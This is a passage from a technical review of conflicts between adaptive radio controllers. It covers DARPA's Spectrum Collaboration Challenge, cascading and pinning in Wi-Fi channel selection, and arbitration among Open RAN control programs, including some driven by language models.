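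To have a single known optimum, Tondwalkar and Kwasinski rewarded both radios for their combined throughput. Real radios would need to exchange messages to calculate that reward. It also removes most of the conflict between them, so the 99% figure does not show how well two selfish radios would do. Tondwalkar and Kwasinski argue that selfish radios would also settle at an equilibrium if they learned for long enough and experimented rarely enough, but that equilibrium may not be a good one.

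Learning was also slow. In one of the paper's comparisons, a phase lasted 6,250 learning steps. At that length, 1,500 phases would take more than nine million steps for two radios. The method of checking the answer also does not scale. A computer can search all 196 combinations for two radios with 14 options each, but ten such radios have about 290 billion combinations.

### DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge

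Unlike these simulations, the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge included radios that separate teams had designed to compete with each other. DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched it in 2016 and held the final in October 2019. Teams built radio networks that had to share a band without a central authority to assign frequencies.

The competition took place in Colosseum, an emulator with 128 two-antenna software-defined radios, which process signals in software. The radios were real hardware, but their signals passed through a computer system that calculated what each antenna would have received in a city, an open field or a shopping centre. Colosseum could model more than 65,000 paths between 256 devices at once. The networks could react to one another, which is impossible with recordings, and the organisers could still control the conditions.

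A review in the FCC Technological Advisory Council's *The Importance of Artificial Intelligence and Data for the Telecommunications Industry* (2021), written for the US communications regulator, describes the final rules. In each match, five teams, each with a network of ten radios, shared at most 40 MHz. The organisers gave each network a set of data flows to deliver, with requirements such as a minimum throughput or a maximum delay. A flow that missed its requirement earned nothing. The available spectrum and the radios' positions could change during a match.

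Under the scoring rules, every team received the lowest team's score if that score was below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the teams would otherwise score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 30. All five then receive 30. If the strongest team gives up enough spectrum to lift the weakest to 50, and its own score drops to 80, it receives 80 instead of 30. Once every team has reached the threshold, however, each does best by taking whatever spectrum it can use.

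A separate data link let the networks exchange messages in a common format. Each network had to report its spectrum use, the location of its radios and how well its traffic flows were performing. It also had to estimate its own score, unless it rated itself above the threshold. As part of qualification for the final, the organisers compared the reports with what the radios had done, to discourage false reporting.

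The winning team's slides, *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (2020), describe a controller that divided the band into 40 channels and 10 time slots, then chose which of 100 or more flows to send in each of the 400 resulting pockets of spectrum. With 100 flows, there are 100⁴⁰⁰ possible schedules. To narrow the choice, the controller combined its own measurements with the other teams' reports and estimated the interference from a map of everyone's positions.

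### The final and the obstacles to collaboration

Ten teams reached the final. DARPA (2019) describes five elimination rounds that posed different problems, such as shrinking bandwidth and surges in traffic. The five remaining teams then played a sixth round that added older radio systems sensitive to interference. GatorWings, from the University of Florida, won the $2 million first prize by a single point over MarmotE, a team of current and former Vanderbilt researchers. GatorWings had finished fifth and sixth in the preliminary tournaments.

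DARPA concluded that collaborating autonomous networks can beat the usual static spectrum assignment. The FCC Technological Advisory Council, which was more cautious, reports that five networks together carried more data when they shared the spectrum than when an administrator gave each its own part. But it found no sign that anyone had modelled how a real administrator would divide the spectrum, including how much each network would get, and a poor division would make sharing look better than it is.

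The two accounts also differ on how much machine learning contributed. DARPA credits GatorWings with using reinforcement learning to make the best of each pocket of spectrum. According to the council, which heard presentations from GatorWings and MarmotE, both teams acknowledged that trained algorithms had been of limited use in raising their scores. Both accounts could be right if reinforcement learning made a small difference, since one point decided the contest. Either way, the result is better evidence for sharing information under well-designed rules than for learned controllers. Most teams had begun with fixed rules and added learning later.

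The council lists several obstacles to collaboration. The teams did not know the threshold in advance, and it often changed during a match, so they could not be sure of their own scores or anyone else's. Even with the message link, they did not know how the other networks would choose their frequencies. A network also had no way to indicate in its messages that a different frequency would work just as well for it, and this information would have made many conflicts easy to resolve. With so many opponents and such short matches, the teams had too little data to train an algorithm to predict what the others would do.

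The FCC Technological Advisory Council found that the scoring sometimes gave teams an incentive to lower rivals' scores by jamming them, and that this reduced the total data delivered. One likely reason is that prizes depended on rank. In the example above, the team heading for fourth place would tie with the leader if the weakest team stayed below the threshold. The organisers changed the rules several times over the three years because the teams were not sharing enough. A designer who chooses a cooperative reward should expect similar rounds of testing and correction.

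One competitor's records show how difficult conditions were even with messages. In *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*, Jameel, Mohamed and colleagues (2020) analysed data from their own team's ten radios in the last two practice events before the final. In the first event, 32.9% of 6.5 million data frames failed, and in the second, 27.4% of 11.7 million failed. The team partly randomised its channel choices in the first event, and each link changed channel an average of 35 times per match. In the second it used one consistent strategy, and the average was 21. The error rate was lower in the event with fewer channel changes, but the matches also differed, so the change of strategy may not be the cause.

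Jameel and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict which frames would fail. The most useful inputs were the noise on the link and the way the radio had encoded the data. Adding the rest of their records, including the spectrum use that other teams had reported, usually made the predictions worse. The measured noise may already have included most of the interference from other teams. If so, those teams' reports would add little, and the error rates alone could not show how many failures were collisions.

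Engineers have continued to use the emulator since the competition ended. *Colosseum: The Open RAN Digital Twin* (2024) describes two experiments. In one, a cellular network learned to recognise Wi-Fi users in the same band. In the other, a cellular network left a band when a radar appeared. Testing this in the emulator avoids harm to a real radar if the network fails to leave in time.

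## Finding and stopping chains of channel changes in Wi-Fi

Wi-Fi access points, which connect phones and laptops to a network, already adapt to one another in ordinary buildings. The US network equipment maker Cisco introduced automatic channel and power selection for its access points in 2005, and other manufacturers sell similar systems. Cisco's documents describe chains of channel changes as a known fault and explain how to limit them.

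### How access points choose their settings

According to Cisco's guide to controller software release 4.1, an early version of its system, every access point sends a short message once a minute, and the access points that receive it report its strength. Every ten minutes, a controller collects these reports and measurements of traffic, noise and interference, then looks for a better set of channels. It also lowers an access point's power if the signal from its third-strongest neighbour is above a set level. A separate rule raises the power when several connected devices have weak signals.

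The two power rules can counteract each other. Some laptops stay connected to a distant access point even when a closer one is available, and their weak signals cause the distant access point to raise its power. Cisco notes that in a changeable environment, the other rule may lower it again in a later run.

Each channel change interrupts the connected devices. A laptop uses the same channel as its access point, so when the access point switches, the laptop briefly loses its connection and has to follow or join another access point. A channel that looks slightly better is therefore often not worth switching to. Cisco Meraki's *RRM*, the current documentation for Cisco's cloud-managed access points, describes a setting for how much better a new channel must be before an access point switches to it.

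Most of these systems follow fixed rules. The *09-Radio Resources Management Configuration Guide* from H3C, a Chinese manufacturer, describes a controller that looks for a new channel when errors, interference, retransmissions or noise pass a threshold. It moves the access point only if the best channel beats the current one by more than a set tolerance. Not every product relies on fixed rules alone, since Cisco now also offers what it calls AI-Enhanced RRM. Experience with these systems is mainly evidence about devices that adapt to each other, and only indirect evidence about devices that learn.

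Fixed rules can interact badly too. In the 2.4 GHz band, manufacturers may use different sets of non-overlapping channels, such as 1, 6 and 11 or 3, 8 and 13, but channels in one set overlap those in the other. H3C's access points detect which set other manufacturers' devices nearby use most, and switch to it. This works if the other devices keep their channels. If they followed the same rule and updated at the same time, the two groups would swap sets and still overlap.

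### Cascading and pinning

*Pinning and Cascading Avoidance in Dynamic Channel Assignment for Wireless LANS* (Tosic, Shetty and Chan, 2010), a patent application that Cisco filed in March 2009, describes two related faults. Cascading is the chain of changes described earlier, which the application calls a domino effect. Pinning occurs when one badly placed access point prevents others from moving to better channels.

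As an example of cascading, suppose six access points, A to F, are lined up along a corridor, and each receives signals only from those next to it. Another company's network fills channel 11, so A, C and E use channel 1, and B, D and F use channel 6. The gaps between access points widen from A to F, so neighbors farther along would interfere less if they shared a channel. A and B would each receive 10 units of interference from the other, B and C 9, C and D 8, D and E 7, and E and F 6.

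No access point has any interference at first. Then a new source that only A can detect adds 20 units of interference on channel 1. Each access point switches channels whenever the other channel has less interference.

| Step | Access point that moves | Channel change | Interference before | Interference just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 to 6 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | B | 6 to 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | C | 1 to 6 | 9 | 8 |
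| 4 | D | 6 to 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | E | 1 to 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | F | 6 to 1 | 6 | 0 |

The chain left the row free of interference, but it interrupted the devices on all six access points to solve a problem that only A had. B, C, D and E each moved for an immediate gain of one unit. If one access point moves every ten minutes, the disturbance takes 50 minutes to reach F. If the new source then switches to channel 6, the whole row changes back.

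A deadband is the simplest defence. If access points ignore any gain below 3 units, A moves but B does not, because it would gain only 1, and the chain stops. The drawback is that A and B each receive 10 units from the other for as long as the source remains.

Pinning comes from the rule for accepting a new channel plan. In release 4.1, Cisco's controller looked for a plan that improved the worst-performing access point by at least 5 decibels. Tosic and colleagues show how a rule based on the worst access point can fail in a building with 24 access points. Twelve are about 12 metres apart and the other twelve are about 30 metres apart. The worst-performing one is always in the dense half, where every channel is crowded, so no plan can improve it enough. The controller therefore changes nothing, and the twelve widely spaced access points may all stay on the same channel even though three channels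 are available.

### Keeping each change local

Tosic and colleagues replace the single building-wide search with many small ones. In each session, the controller works as follows:

1. List all the access points as candidates.
2. Pick one, for example by alternating between the candidate with the worst score and a random one.
3. Find the candidate's best channel, using a score that combines noise and interference.
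4. Identify its neighbours. Those one hop away hear the candidate above a set strength. Those two hops away hear a one-hop neighbour but not the candidate.
5. Work out which channels would suit these neighbours if the candidate moved.
6. Check whether the candidate would gain enough, and whether the neighbourhood as a whole would.
7. If the plan passes, change the candidate and, where it helps, its one-hop neighbours. Access points farther away keep their channels.
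8. Remove the candidate and its neighbours from the list, and repeat until the list is empty.

The random picks prevent pinning, because access points outside the crowded area also get a turn. Step 7 limits cascading. For roughly the first 100 minutes after installation, a plan needs to pass only one of the two checks in step 6, and only one-hop neighbours leave the list. After that, a plan must pass both checks, and two-hop neighbours also leave the list.

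In the corridor, suppose each check requires a gain of 3 units. If A moves to channel 6, B is slightly better off on channel 1, and C must stay where it is. A then has no interference, but B and C each receive 9 units from the other. A easily passes its own check, but the neighbourhood's total falls by only 2 units, from 20 to 18. In the early stage, the controller would accept this plan and change the channels of two access points. Later, it would reject the plan, which keeps the channels stable but leaves A with all 20 units of interference.

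Tosic and colleagues conclude that no single access point can ever cause a cascade under this method, but their argument covers only one local search at a time. In the early stage, C is still on the list after A's turn. If the controller picks C next, moving C and D cuts the total in C's neighbourhood from 18 to 14, which is enough to pass. A third search centred on E would then complete the chain. They accept some cascading in this stage because they consider pinning the greater danger there. They support the method with reasoning about its design and give no measurements from a network.

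### Diagnosing a chain from the logs

An operator who sees frequent channel changes needs to know whether the access points are reacting to each other, to outside interference or to radar, which requires them to leave the channel immediately. The logs usually contain enough information to begin the diagnosis. Cisco Meraki's event log records radar detections and channel changes, with the conditions before and after each change. Cisco's release 4.1 counts the changes, reports how long access points have kept their channels, and can show which measurement led to a change.

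The abbreviation DFS (dynamic frequency selection) can mislead someone comparing logs from different manufacturers. Cisco Meraki uses it for radar events, whereas H3C uses it for any automatic choice of channel.

| Sign | Radar | Outside interference | Mutual reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Immediately after a detection | At the next run after noise or interference rises | One after another, often one run apart |
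| Location | Access points that detect the radar | Access points near the source | Spreads from neighbour to neighbour |
| Channel they leave | The radar's | The source's | One that a neighbour has just joined |
| Effect of freezing an access point in the middle | Changes continue | Changes continue | Changes beyond it stop |

An operator can check for these signs in five steps:

1. Export at least a week of channel changes, with the time, the old and new channels and the stated reason. Add a list of which access points hear each other.
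2. Mark every change that follows a radar detection. Keep the later changes nearby in the analysis, because an access point that leaves for radar can start a cascade among its neighbours.
3. Compare the remaining changes with the noise and interference recorded just before them. If several access points near one spot all left the same channel, look for an outside source.
4. Count how often an access point moves just after a neighbour has joined its channel. If access points change in 5% of all runs but in 30% of the runs that follow such an arrival, they are probably reacting to each other.
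5. Freeze a few access points in the middle of the suspected chain, and alternate frozen days with normal ones so that a quiet day does not distort the result.

In the corridor, freezing C on channel 1 would stop the chain before it reached D, though A and B could still change channels. If D, E and F kept changing, they would be reacting to something else. A frozen access point must still be able to leave its channel when it detects radar.

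Timing is weaker evidence when one controller manages every access point, because it can apply a whole chain of changes in a single run. The location of the changes and the freezing test then matter more. Operators should also check whether the lead controller has changed. In Cisco's release 4.1, controllers elect a leader, and a new leader with different power thresholds may adjust power throughout the group.

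The same software has an on-demand mode, in which the controller calculates new settings once and keeps them until the operator asks again. This allows a broader test, in which the operator leaves the settings fixed for a week. If service is no worse that week, the automatic changes were not worth the interruptions.

### Interval, sensitivity and anchor time

Once an operator has confirmed that access points are reacting to each other, three settings can reduce the disruption.

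The interval is the time between runs. Cisco's early software ran every ten minutes, and an update to release 4.1 let operators choose an interval in hours. Cisco's guide to its current controllers, updated in July 2026, still covers this setting. Cisco Meraki updates channels every 30 minutes. A longer interval gives brief interference time to pass, but it does not reduce the number of moves in a chain that has started. With three hours between moves, the corridor's 50-minute cascade would take 15 hours. The access points must also take measurements more often than the controller runs, or the controller will use old information.

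The sensitivity setting determines the deadband, which manufacturers usually call hysteresis. Higher sensitivity means a smaller deadband and more channel changes. In the updated release 4.1, Cisco's high, medium and low settings required improvements of 5, 20 and 35 decibels at 5 GHz, and 5, 15 and 30 decibels at 2.4 GHz. These values may not apply to newer software. Cisco Meraki offers a similar choice, and its system also rejects a change that would significantly harm the neighbours.

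Cisco's release 4.1 begins a start-up phase at an hour called the anchor time. For 100 minutes, the controller runs every ten minutes with a deadband of only 5 decibels, then returns to the chosen interval. An office might choose an hour at night, when the changes would disturb few people, but the resulting plan would be based on interference in an empty building. To avoid busy periods, H3C lets operators schedule channel selection for set times, and Cisco Meraki limits routine changes to quiet periods on access points that have no separate radio for scanning.

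### Networks that learn one at a time or all at once

Learned controllers face the same problem. Wilhelmi, Cano and colleagues (2017), in *Collaborative Spatial Reuse in Wireless Networks via Selfish Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated four networks in a grid, each with one access point and one connected device. Each network chose one of three shared channels and one of four power levels. Its selfish reward was its own throughput as a fraction of what it would get without interference.

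The arrangement with the highest sum of the logarithms of the four throughputs gives 441 Mbit/s in total, or 110 per network, although the paper prints 106. Over 10,000 rounds, all four bandit algorithms came close to this on average. With four networks on three channels, two must share. Under three of the algorithms, the networks kept changing channel and their throughput swung between good and poor. The fourth, Thompson sampling, picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. Under it, each network mostly settled on one option, and throughput was much steadier.

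Wilhelmi and colleagues also compared concurrent learning, in which all the networks choose at once, with ordered learning, in which they take turns. Taking turns gives each network several rounds to measure a choice while the others change only gradually. On the grid, ordered learning made throughput much steadier and lowered its average only slightly. This agrees with the earlier theory that staggered updates reduce overshooting.

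In 100 random layouts for each group size, from two to eight networks, taking turns again made three of the algorithms more stable but did not help Thompson sampling. Learning easily beat fixed settings with two or four networks. Its advantage shrank with six or eight, and the EXP3 algorithm did worse than not adapting.

These simulations leave out the service that devices lose at every channel change, so they make the algorithms that change channels most often look better than they are. The number of rounds is also a practical obstacle. If a network needed ten minutes to test each setting, 10,000 rounds would take 69 days.

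### Rewards that count the neighbours

Wilhelmi, Barrachina-Muñoz and colleagues (2018), in *Potential and Pitfalls of Multi-Armed Bandits for Decentralized Spatial Reuse in WLANs*, added Wi-Fi's listen-before-talk rule. Each network could choose its channel, its power and how strong a signal had to be to make it wait. The effect of a setting depended heavily on the layout. In one pair of networks, ignoring weak signals raised the average throughput from 57 to 113 Mbit/s, because both could transmit at once without harm. In another pair, the same setting cut throughput to almost zero, because the signals collided at the receivers. When the networks also lowered their power, throughput rose to 62 Mbit/s.

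The 2018 simulations compared the selfish reward with one based on the lowest throughput among overlapping networks. All the learners in the table use Thompson sampling.

| Layout | Selfish reward | Reward based on the worst-served network |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks, one with a longer link | The one with the longer link starves | It recovers, and the other gives up some throughput |
| Four in a grid, with little interference between them | All reach the best setting | All reach the best setting |
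| Devices more exposed to other networks | None reaches the best setting | None reaches the best setting |

In the exposed layout, the best arrangement requires every network to transmit at low power. A network that tries this alone suffers interference from the others, so it learns that low power is a poor choice. A shared reward does not solve this, because the networks still experiment separately and rarely all choose low power at once.

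The choice of which neighbours to include in a shared reward also matters, because counting too few hides harm and counting too many adds noise. In one of Wilhelmi and colleagues' layouts, the middle network of three starved only when both outer ones transmitted together. Neither outer network's signal was strong enough by itself to count as a cause, so they did not adjust until the reward included all three. In another layout, two networks did not affect each other, but one had a poor link. When the reward included both, the network with the good link kept changing its settings in response to a low score it could not improve. The simulations also assume that each network can measure its neighbours' throughput perfectly, which real networks cannot do.

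In 50 random layouts with two to eight networks, both rewards raised average throughput within 500 rounds, and most of the gain came in the first 200. The baseline kept every network on channel 1 at full power, which is easy to beat because simply dividing the networks between the two available channels would probably have helped too. In dense layouts, the selfish reward gave higher average throughput.

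The selfish reward also did better on Jain's fairness index, which is 1 when all throughputs are equal and falls as they diverge. Such comparisons can depend on the fairness measure. Wilhelmi and colleagues point out that two networks with 50 Mbit/s each have about the same sum of log throughputs as two with 120 and 20 Mbit/s. On Jain's index, the equal pair scores 1 and the unequal pair 0.66.

Thompson sampling was the steadiest method in these experiments, but in more recent single-channel simulations by Szczech and colleagues, a version of it left all but one radio nearly silent. Their model is simpler than Wi-Fi, but the result is a reason to test the method with many more networks than channels.

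Operators would need the same log checks for controllers with frozen policies, such as those of Paz and colleagues, because these controllers still react to their neighbours.

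## Preventing conflicts between controllers in one cellular network

Wi-Fi networks disturb each other because each has its own controller. In newer cellular networks, several controllers can adjust the same base station, so they can conflict even when no neighbouring network reacts to them.

The radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to base stations, and Open RAN is a way of building it from parts made by different companies. An industry group, the O-RAN Alliance, specifies the interfaces between the parts, so an operator can install control programs from several vendors. Programs called xApps adjust base stations every 10 milliseconds to 1 second, while others, called rApps, act at intervals of more than a second. One vendor's program may be designed to save energy and another's to raise data rates, and neither vendor has to know about the other.

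Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025) point out in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* that the specifications do not allow untrained xApps. A learned xApp is therefore normally deployed with a frozen policy, but that policy still responds to changes that other programs make to the network.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three types of conflict. Adamczyk and Kliks (2023), in *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC*, give an example of each:

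- In a direct conflict, two programs change the same setting. One assigns a phone to a cell, and immediately afterwards another assigns it to a different cell.
- In an indirect conflict, two programs change different settings that affect the same part of the network's operation. One tilts an antenna, and the other changes the offset that favours one cell over its neighbour. Both move the boundary at which phones switch cells, and it can fluctuate heavily as the programs react to each other.
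- In an implicit conflict, the connection is hard to see. One program improves service for a group of users while another tries to reduce the number of handovers (switches between cells), and each may undo some of the other's work.

An operator can find direct conflicts by comparing the lists of settings that the programs control. To find indirect conflicts, the operator also needs a list of which settings affect the same thing. Implicit conflicts usually become visible only after service has suffered, so Adamczyk and Kliks propose watching for drops in performance and keeping a tally of which changes came shortly before them.

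Even in a direct conflict, a program can attribute a result to the wrong assignment. In the example above, only the second assignment takes effect, but the first program may record the result as an effect of its own. If that program is still learning, the error enters its training data.

### Two agents that share a budget

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, set up an indirect conflict on a working 5G software system. The whole system ran on one server, with a simulated radio link and a 20 MHz channel divided into 51 resource blocks, the units of spectrum that a base station assigns.

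Two devices used different services. Service 1 needed a delay of at most 18 milliseconds, and service 2 needed at least 8 Mbit/s. Each service had a quota of blocks, and a cap limited the total. If the quotas added up to more than the cap, the base station reduced them in proportion. For example, with quotas of 28 and 18 and a cap of 40, the services would get about 24 and 16 blocks.

Two agents, designed as rApps, adjusted these numbers every five seconds according to fixed rules. The latency agent added two blocks to service 1's quota whenever the delay was too long, and could enlarge service 2's quota if throughput fell too low. The energy agent cut the cap by two blocks when the network used less than 72% of it, and raised it by two when use exceeded 92%.

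The two rules work against each other. The latency agent creates spare capacity to keep traffic from queuing. The energy agent treats that capacity as waste and cuts the cap. The smaller cap lengthens the delay, so the latency agent requests more capacity. Neither agent has access to the other's goals or actions. Each also acts on old information, because a change takes about seven seconds to show up in the next decision, including the five-second wait between decisions.

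The conflict grows if the gain g, the product of the two agents' responses, exceeds 1. Suppose the latency agent adds 1.5 blocks to the quota for every block cut from the cap, and the energy agent cuts the cap by 0.8 blocks for every block added to the quota. Then g = 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so a cut of one block leads to a further cut of 1.2, then 1.44. If the latency agent added only 0.5 blocks, g would be 0.4 and the conflict would fade.

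Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that if g is above 1, the delay turns this growth into a limit cycle, a swing that repeats forever. An agent that decides every five seconds using information seven seconds old takes two steps before the result of the first reaches it, so it overshoots by at least four blocks. As with learners in the two-channel model, larger steps and older measurements make the overshoot worse. The quotas and the cap have upper and lower limits and move in whole steps, so they have a finite number of combinations. A system that follows fixed rules must therefore eventually return to an earlier combination and repeat the same sequence from then on.

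This proof sketch has a gap, because a system that stays in one state also repeats itself. In this loop, a larger quota leads to a smaller cap, which leads to a larger quota, so the agents could push both numbers to their limits and stay there. The paper also gives no measured value of g.

### What the runs showed

Each run lasted six minutes and included two 90-second surges, during which the traffic offered to service 1 rose from 15 to 22 Mbit/s. The table gives averages over five runs of each set-up. Swings are measured in resource blocks and exclude the first 40 seconds.

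| Measure | No agents | Latency agent alone | Both agents | Both agents with an arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing in service 1's quota | 0 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Swing in the cap | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| Swing in the cap from the second surge on | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Time service 1 exceeded its delay limit | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |
| Time service 2 was below its minimum throughput | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |

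In three of the five runs with both agents active, the cap moved again after the second surge began. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat this recurrence as central evidence that the agents destabilise each other. But the movements were 2, 2 and 6 blocks. Two blocks is a single step, and only the 6-block movement exceeds the four-block minimum that the theory predicts.

The comparison with a single agent is also weaker than it looks. The cap stayed still when the latency agent ran alone because that agent cannot change the cap. The paper states that the swing vanishes when either agent runs alone, but it reports no run with only the energy agent, which would have been more informative. Service 1's quota swung more with the latency agent alone than with both agents.

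Service 2 also suffered more when the latency agent ran alone, so starvation did not require a conflict between agents. A single agent could cause it by taking spectrum without accounting enough for the other service. That may not fully explain the starvation, because the proportional rule would still have left service 2 with about 12 blocks if service 1's quota had risen to all 51 while service 2's stayed at its starting value of 18. In an earlier check with two devices, 13 blocks carried 19 Mbit/s, far above the 8 Mbit/s minimum. The team had found that the radio simulator itself could starve one of two devices under heavy load. Processor use was low during the agents' runs, which is evidence against that cause, so the starvation remains partly unexplained.

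The delay figures are weak evidence about the agents, because the simulated radio link was so noisy that service 1 missed its limit 83% of the time even with fixed settings. The latency agent therefore had reason to request more blocks in most rounds, whatever the energy agent did, so the experiment is a poor test of the step in which a smaller cap lengthens the delay.

### The arbiter

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang then placed an arbiter called AURA between the agents and the base station. Instead of changing a setting directly, an agent proposes a change, and the arbiter accepts it only if it passes three checks:

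1. Feasibility. The quotas must add up to no more than the cap, the cap must not exceed 51 blocks, and service 1 must keep a minimum quota.
2. Dwell time, the minimum wait before a setting that was just changed may change again. AURA uses eight seconds, slightly longer than the loop delay, so that the effect of one change is visible before the next.
3. Deadband. The change must be at least one block.

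If proposals conflict, the arbiter gives priority to restoring service 1's delay limit, then to throughput, then to energy saving. When it rejects a proposal, it notifies the agent which check the proposal failed. The arbiter does not need information about how an agent decides, but it does need an accurate description of the change the agent proposes.

With the arbiter, the swing in the cap fell from 8.4 blocks to 0.4, and the share of time service 2 spent below its minimum throughput fell from 40–55% to 0.3%. Service 1's delay did not improve.

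Of the 548 rejections logged, 537 were for feasibility and 11 for dwell time. The deadband never rejected a proposal, because the agents always moved two blocks at a time. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence for one simple rule, that the cap must not fall below the sum of the quotas. It hardly tests the dwell time, which deals with delay.

The quotas started at 22 and 18 blocks and the cap at 48, which left eight spare blocks. Two increases in service 1's quota and two cuts in the cap use up all eight, leaving the quotas at 26 and 18 and the cap at 44. The latency agent then can't raise the quota and the energy agent can't lower the cap, because either change would put the total of the quotas above the cap. The arbitrated runs settled near this point, so the arbiter stabilized the system by blocking further changes from both agents.

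Service 1 exceeded its delay limit 92.9% of the time there, compared with 82.8% under the original fixed settings. Holding the settings at the same point without any agents gave 87.0%, so part of the difference remains unexplained. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest letting an agent propose a larger quota and a larger cap together, which would break the stalemate.

They also sketch a proof that the arbitrated system always settles. The dwell time ensures that each setting changes only once at a time, based on fresh information. Each accepted change should then improve the most important unmet goal without harming a more important one, so the changes must end, as they do in a potential game. But each setting has its own timer, so the energy agent can cut the cap one second after the latency agent has enlarged a quota, before any measurement reflects the larger quota. The three checks also don't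 reject a cut merely because it would lengthen service 1's delay. A full proof would have to deal with both cases.

Five runs per set-up is a small sample, and the team did not vary the step sizes or the delay. The team plans to test learned agents, but there are no results yet. The standard software poses a problem for any such test, because it acknowledged commands to change the quotas without carrying them out and filled its reports with random data. The team had to write the missing part and check that a larger quota delivered more traffic.

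An operator who gives one controller priority over another is choosing which users get worse service. Adamczyk and Kliks measured this tradeoff in a simulation of 19 base stations, where one program tuned handovers to avoid dropped connections and the other moved phones away from busy cells. Giving the handover program priority reduced handovers by over 7% but blocked more calls. Giving the load-balancing program priority cut blocked calls by over 7% but caused more handovers and dropped connections.

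### Profiling programs before deployment

An operator may prefer to keep conflicting programs out of the network. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that runs each program alone in a test environment. It records how often the program chooses each setting, along with the resulting performance, and then compares these distributions for every pair of programs.

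One measure of conflict between two programs is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, which shows that a conflict exists but not how severe it is. If one program always gives a service 10 blocks, the gap is 1, its maximum, whether the other always gives it 12 or 40. A second measure uses the area between the two curves, which distinguishes these cases. Averaging this second measure over the chosen performance measures gives a severity index from 0 to 1. The operator sets a limit on the index, and the system admits programs in order of priority as long as their conflict with those already admitted stays within the limit.

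In tests on the Colosseum emulator, a pair of programs with an index of 0.21 lost 16% of one service's throughput, and a pair with an index of 0.59 lost 32%. A limit of 0.25 would have admitted only the first pair. The number of blocks also fluctuated more when the programs differed more.

However, each of these programs drew a random allocation from a fixed distribution every 250 milliseconds without reacting to the network, so the swings came from two programs overwriting each other and not from feedback. Brach del Prever and colleagues also profiled three learned programs that shared a goal and found fairly similar profiles, which suggests that programs with the same goal conflict little even when they control different settings.

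Profiling a program requires the vendor's list of the settings it controls, but not the program's code. The operator also needs a separate profile for each combination of traffic, movement and signal conditions it cares about.

The profiles can also help predict joint performance. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) combines the separate distributions, weighting each program by how often it acts. If one acts every 0.1 seconds and another every 5 seconds, the faster one gets 98% of the weight and its choices prevail. If both act at the same rate, the setting may swing between them. The method assumes that neither program's actions much affect the other's decisions. The latency and energy agents would break that assumption, since each responds to conditions that the other creates. Profiling can therefore identify programs that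 have different aims, but a joint test is needed to show whether they will keep reacting to each other's changes.

### Training, merging or scheduling the programs

Vendors could instead train their programs to work together. Zhang, Zhou and Erol-Kantarci (2022), in *Team Learning-Based Resource Allocation for Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN)*, simulated two learned xApps, one that sets transmit power and one that assigns resource blocks to users. The power xApp first sends a tentative choice to the other xApp, which uses it in assigning blocks and sends back its decision. The power xApp then makes its final choice.

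With heavy traffic and fast-moving users, training the two programs jointly gave about 8% more throughput and 64.8% fewer dropped packets than independent learning. The gain was smaller with lighter traffic. Both programs received rewards for throughput, so the result does not show that joint training can reconcile opposed goals such as speed and energy saving. The vendors would also have to let their programs exchange intended actions during training and in service.

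Merging the programs removes the need for them to communicate. In *xApp Distillation*, Erdol, Wang and colleagues (2024) started with two learned xApps. Both could hand phones over to other cells, but one also controlled resource blocks and the other also controlled power. They ran each xApp separately in the network where the merged program would run, recorded its inputs and actions, and trained a single neural network to imitate both.

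In simulation, the merged program had 83.3% fewer outages than jointly trained programs when users needed 10 Mbit/s, and 33.3% fewer than independently trained ones when users needed 50 Mbit/s. Erdol and colleagues assume the operator cannot access the original programs' internal parameters. But their training formula uses the score each program gives to every option, and a vendor's sealed product may not expose those scores. The operator would also have to repeat the process after replacing a program or when network conditions change substantially.

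A scheduler decides which programs may act, without changing the programs themselves. Cinemre and colleagues trained one program to allocate power and another to allocate resource blocks. They trained each separately, while the simulator divided the other resource equally. Running both together reduced performance by 5% with light traffic and slow users, and by 16% with heavy traffic and fast users. They then trained a scheduler that used the average traffic and user speed to choose which programs to activate.

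With only these two programs to choose from, the scheduler did better than running both at once but worse than running either one alone. This was probably because a program's last decision stayed in force after the scheduler switched it off, and the other program had not been trained for that situation. Adding two simple programs that divide power or blocks equally solved the problem and gave the best result. The scheduler could then pair a learned program with the equal division used in that program's training. This method needs no information about a program's internals, but the scheduler must learn how well each combination works in each situation, and an operator who adds a program would probably have to retrain the scheduler.

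### Arbitration for language-model agents

Programs that use large language models pose a further difficulty because they may request something impossible. *xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an arbiter for this case. An xApp requests a performance target, such as a data rate or an energy limit, instead of proposing a setting, and the arbiter works out the settings.

The arbiter never breaks physical limits or the operator's rules, which include guaranteed rates for protected users and limits on how far power and spectrum shares may change in one round. Within those bounds, it first minimises the shortfall on the highest-priority targets, then keeps that result fixed while it does the same for the next priority. Among the remaining options, it balances the optional targets against the size of the change from the previous round. Each program then receives a "conflict certificate"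 showing how far its target was missed and which limit prevented the arbiter from meeting it.

In simulations with four cells and 20 users, the arbiter never broke a physical limit or a guaranteed rate, even when the requests were badly wrong. Carrying out the requests unchanged broke physical limits in 99% of rounds, even when none had been corrupted. Trimming the settings to fit the physical limits still left at least one protected user below the guaranteed rate in 65–92% of rounds.

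Xia and colleagues also connected two live language models, ChatGPT-5.6 to a program that sought higher data rates and Claude Sonnet 5 to one that saved energy. The programs missed their targets in 24% and 29% of rounds with certificates, compared with 79–99% with only a yes-or-no answer or no feedback. The improvement came largely from more realistic requests, so it is evidence of better negotiation rather than better service.

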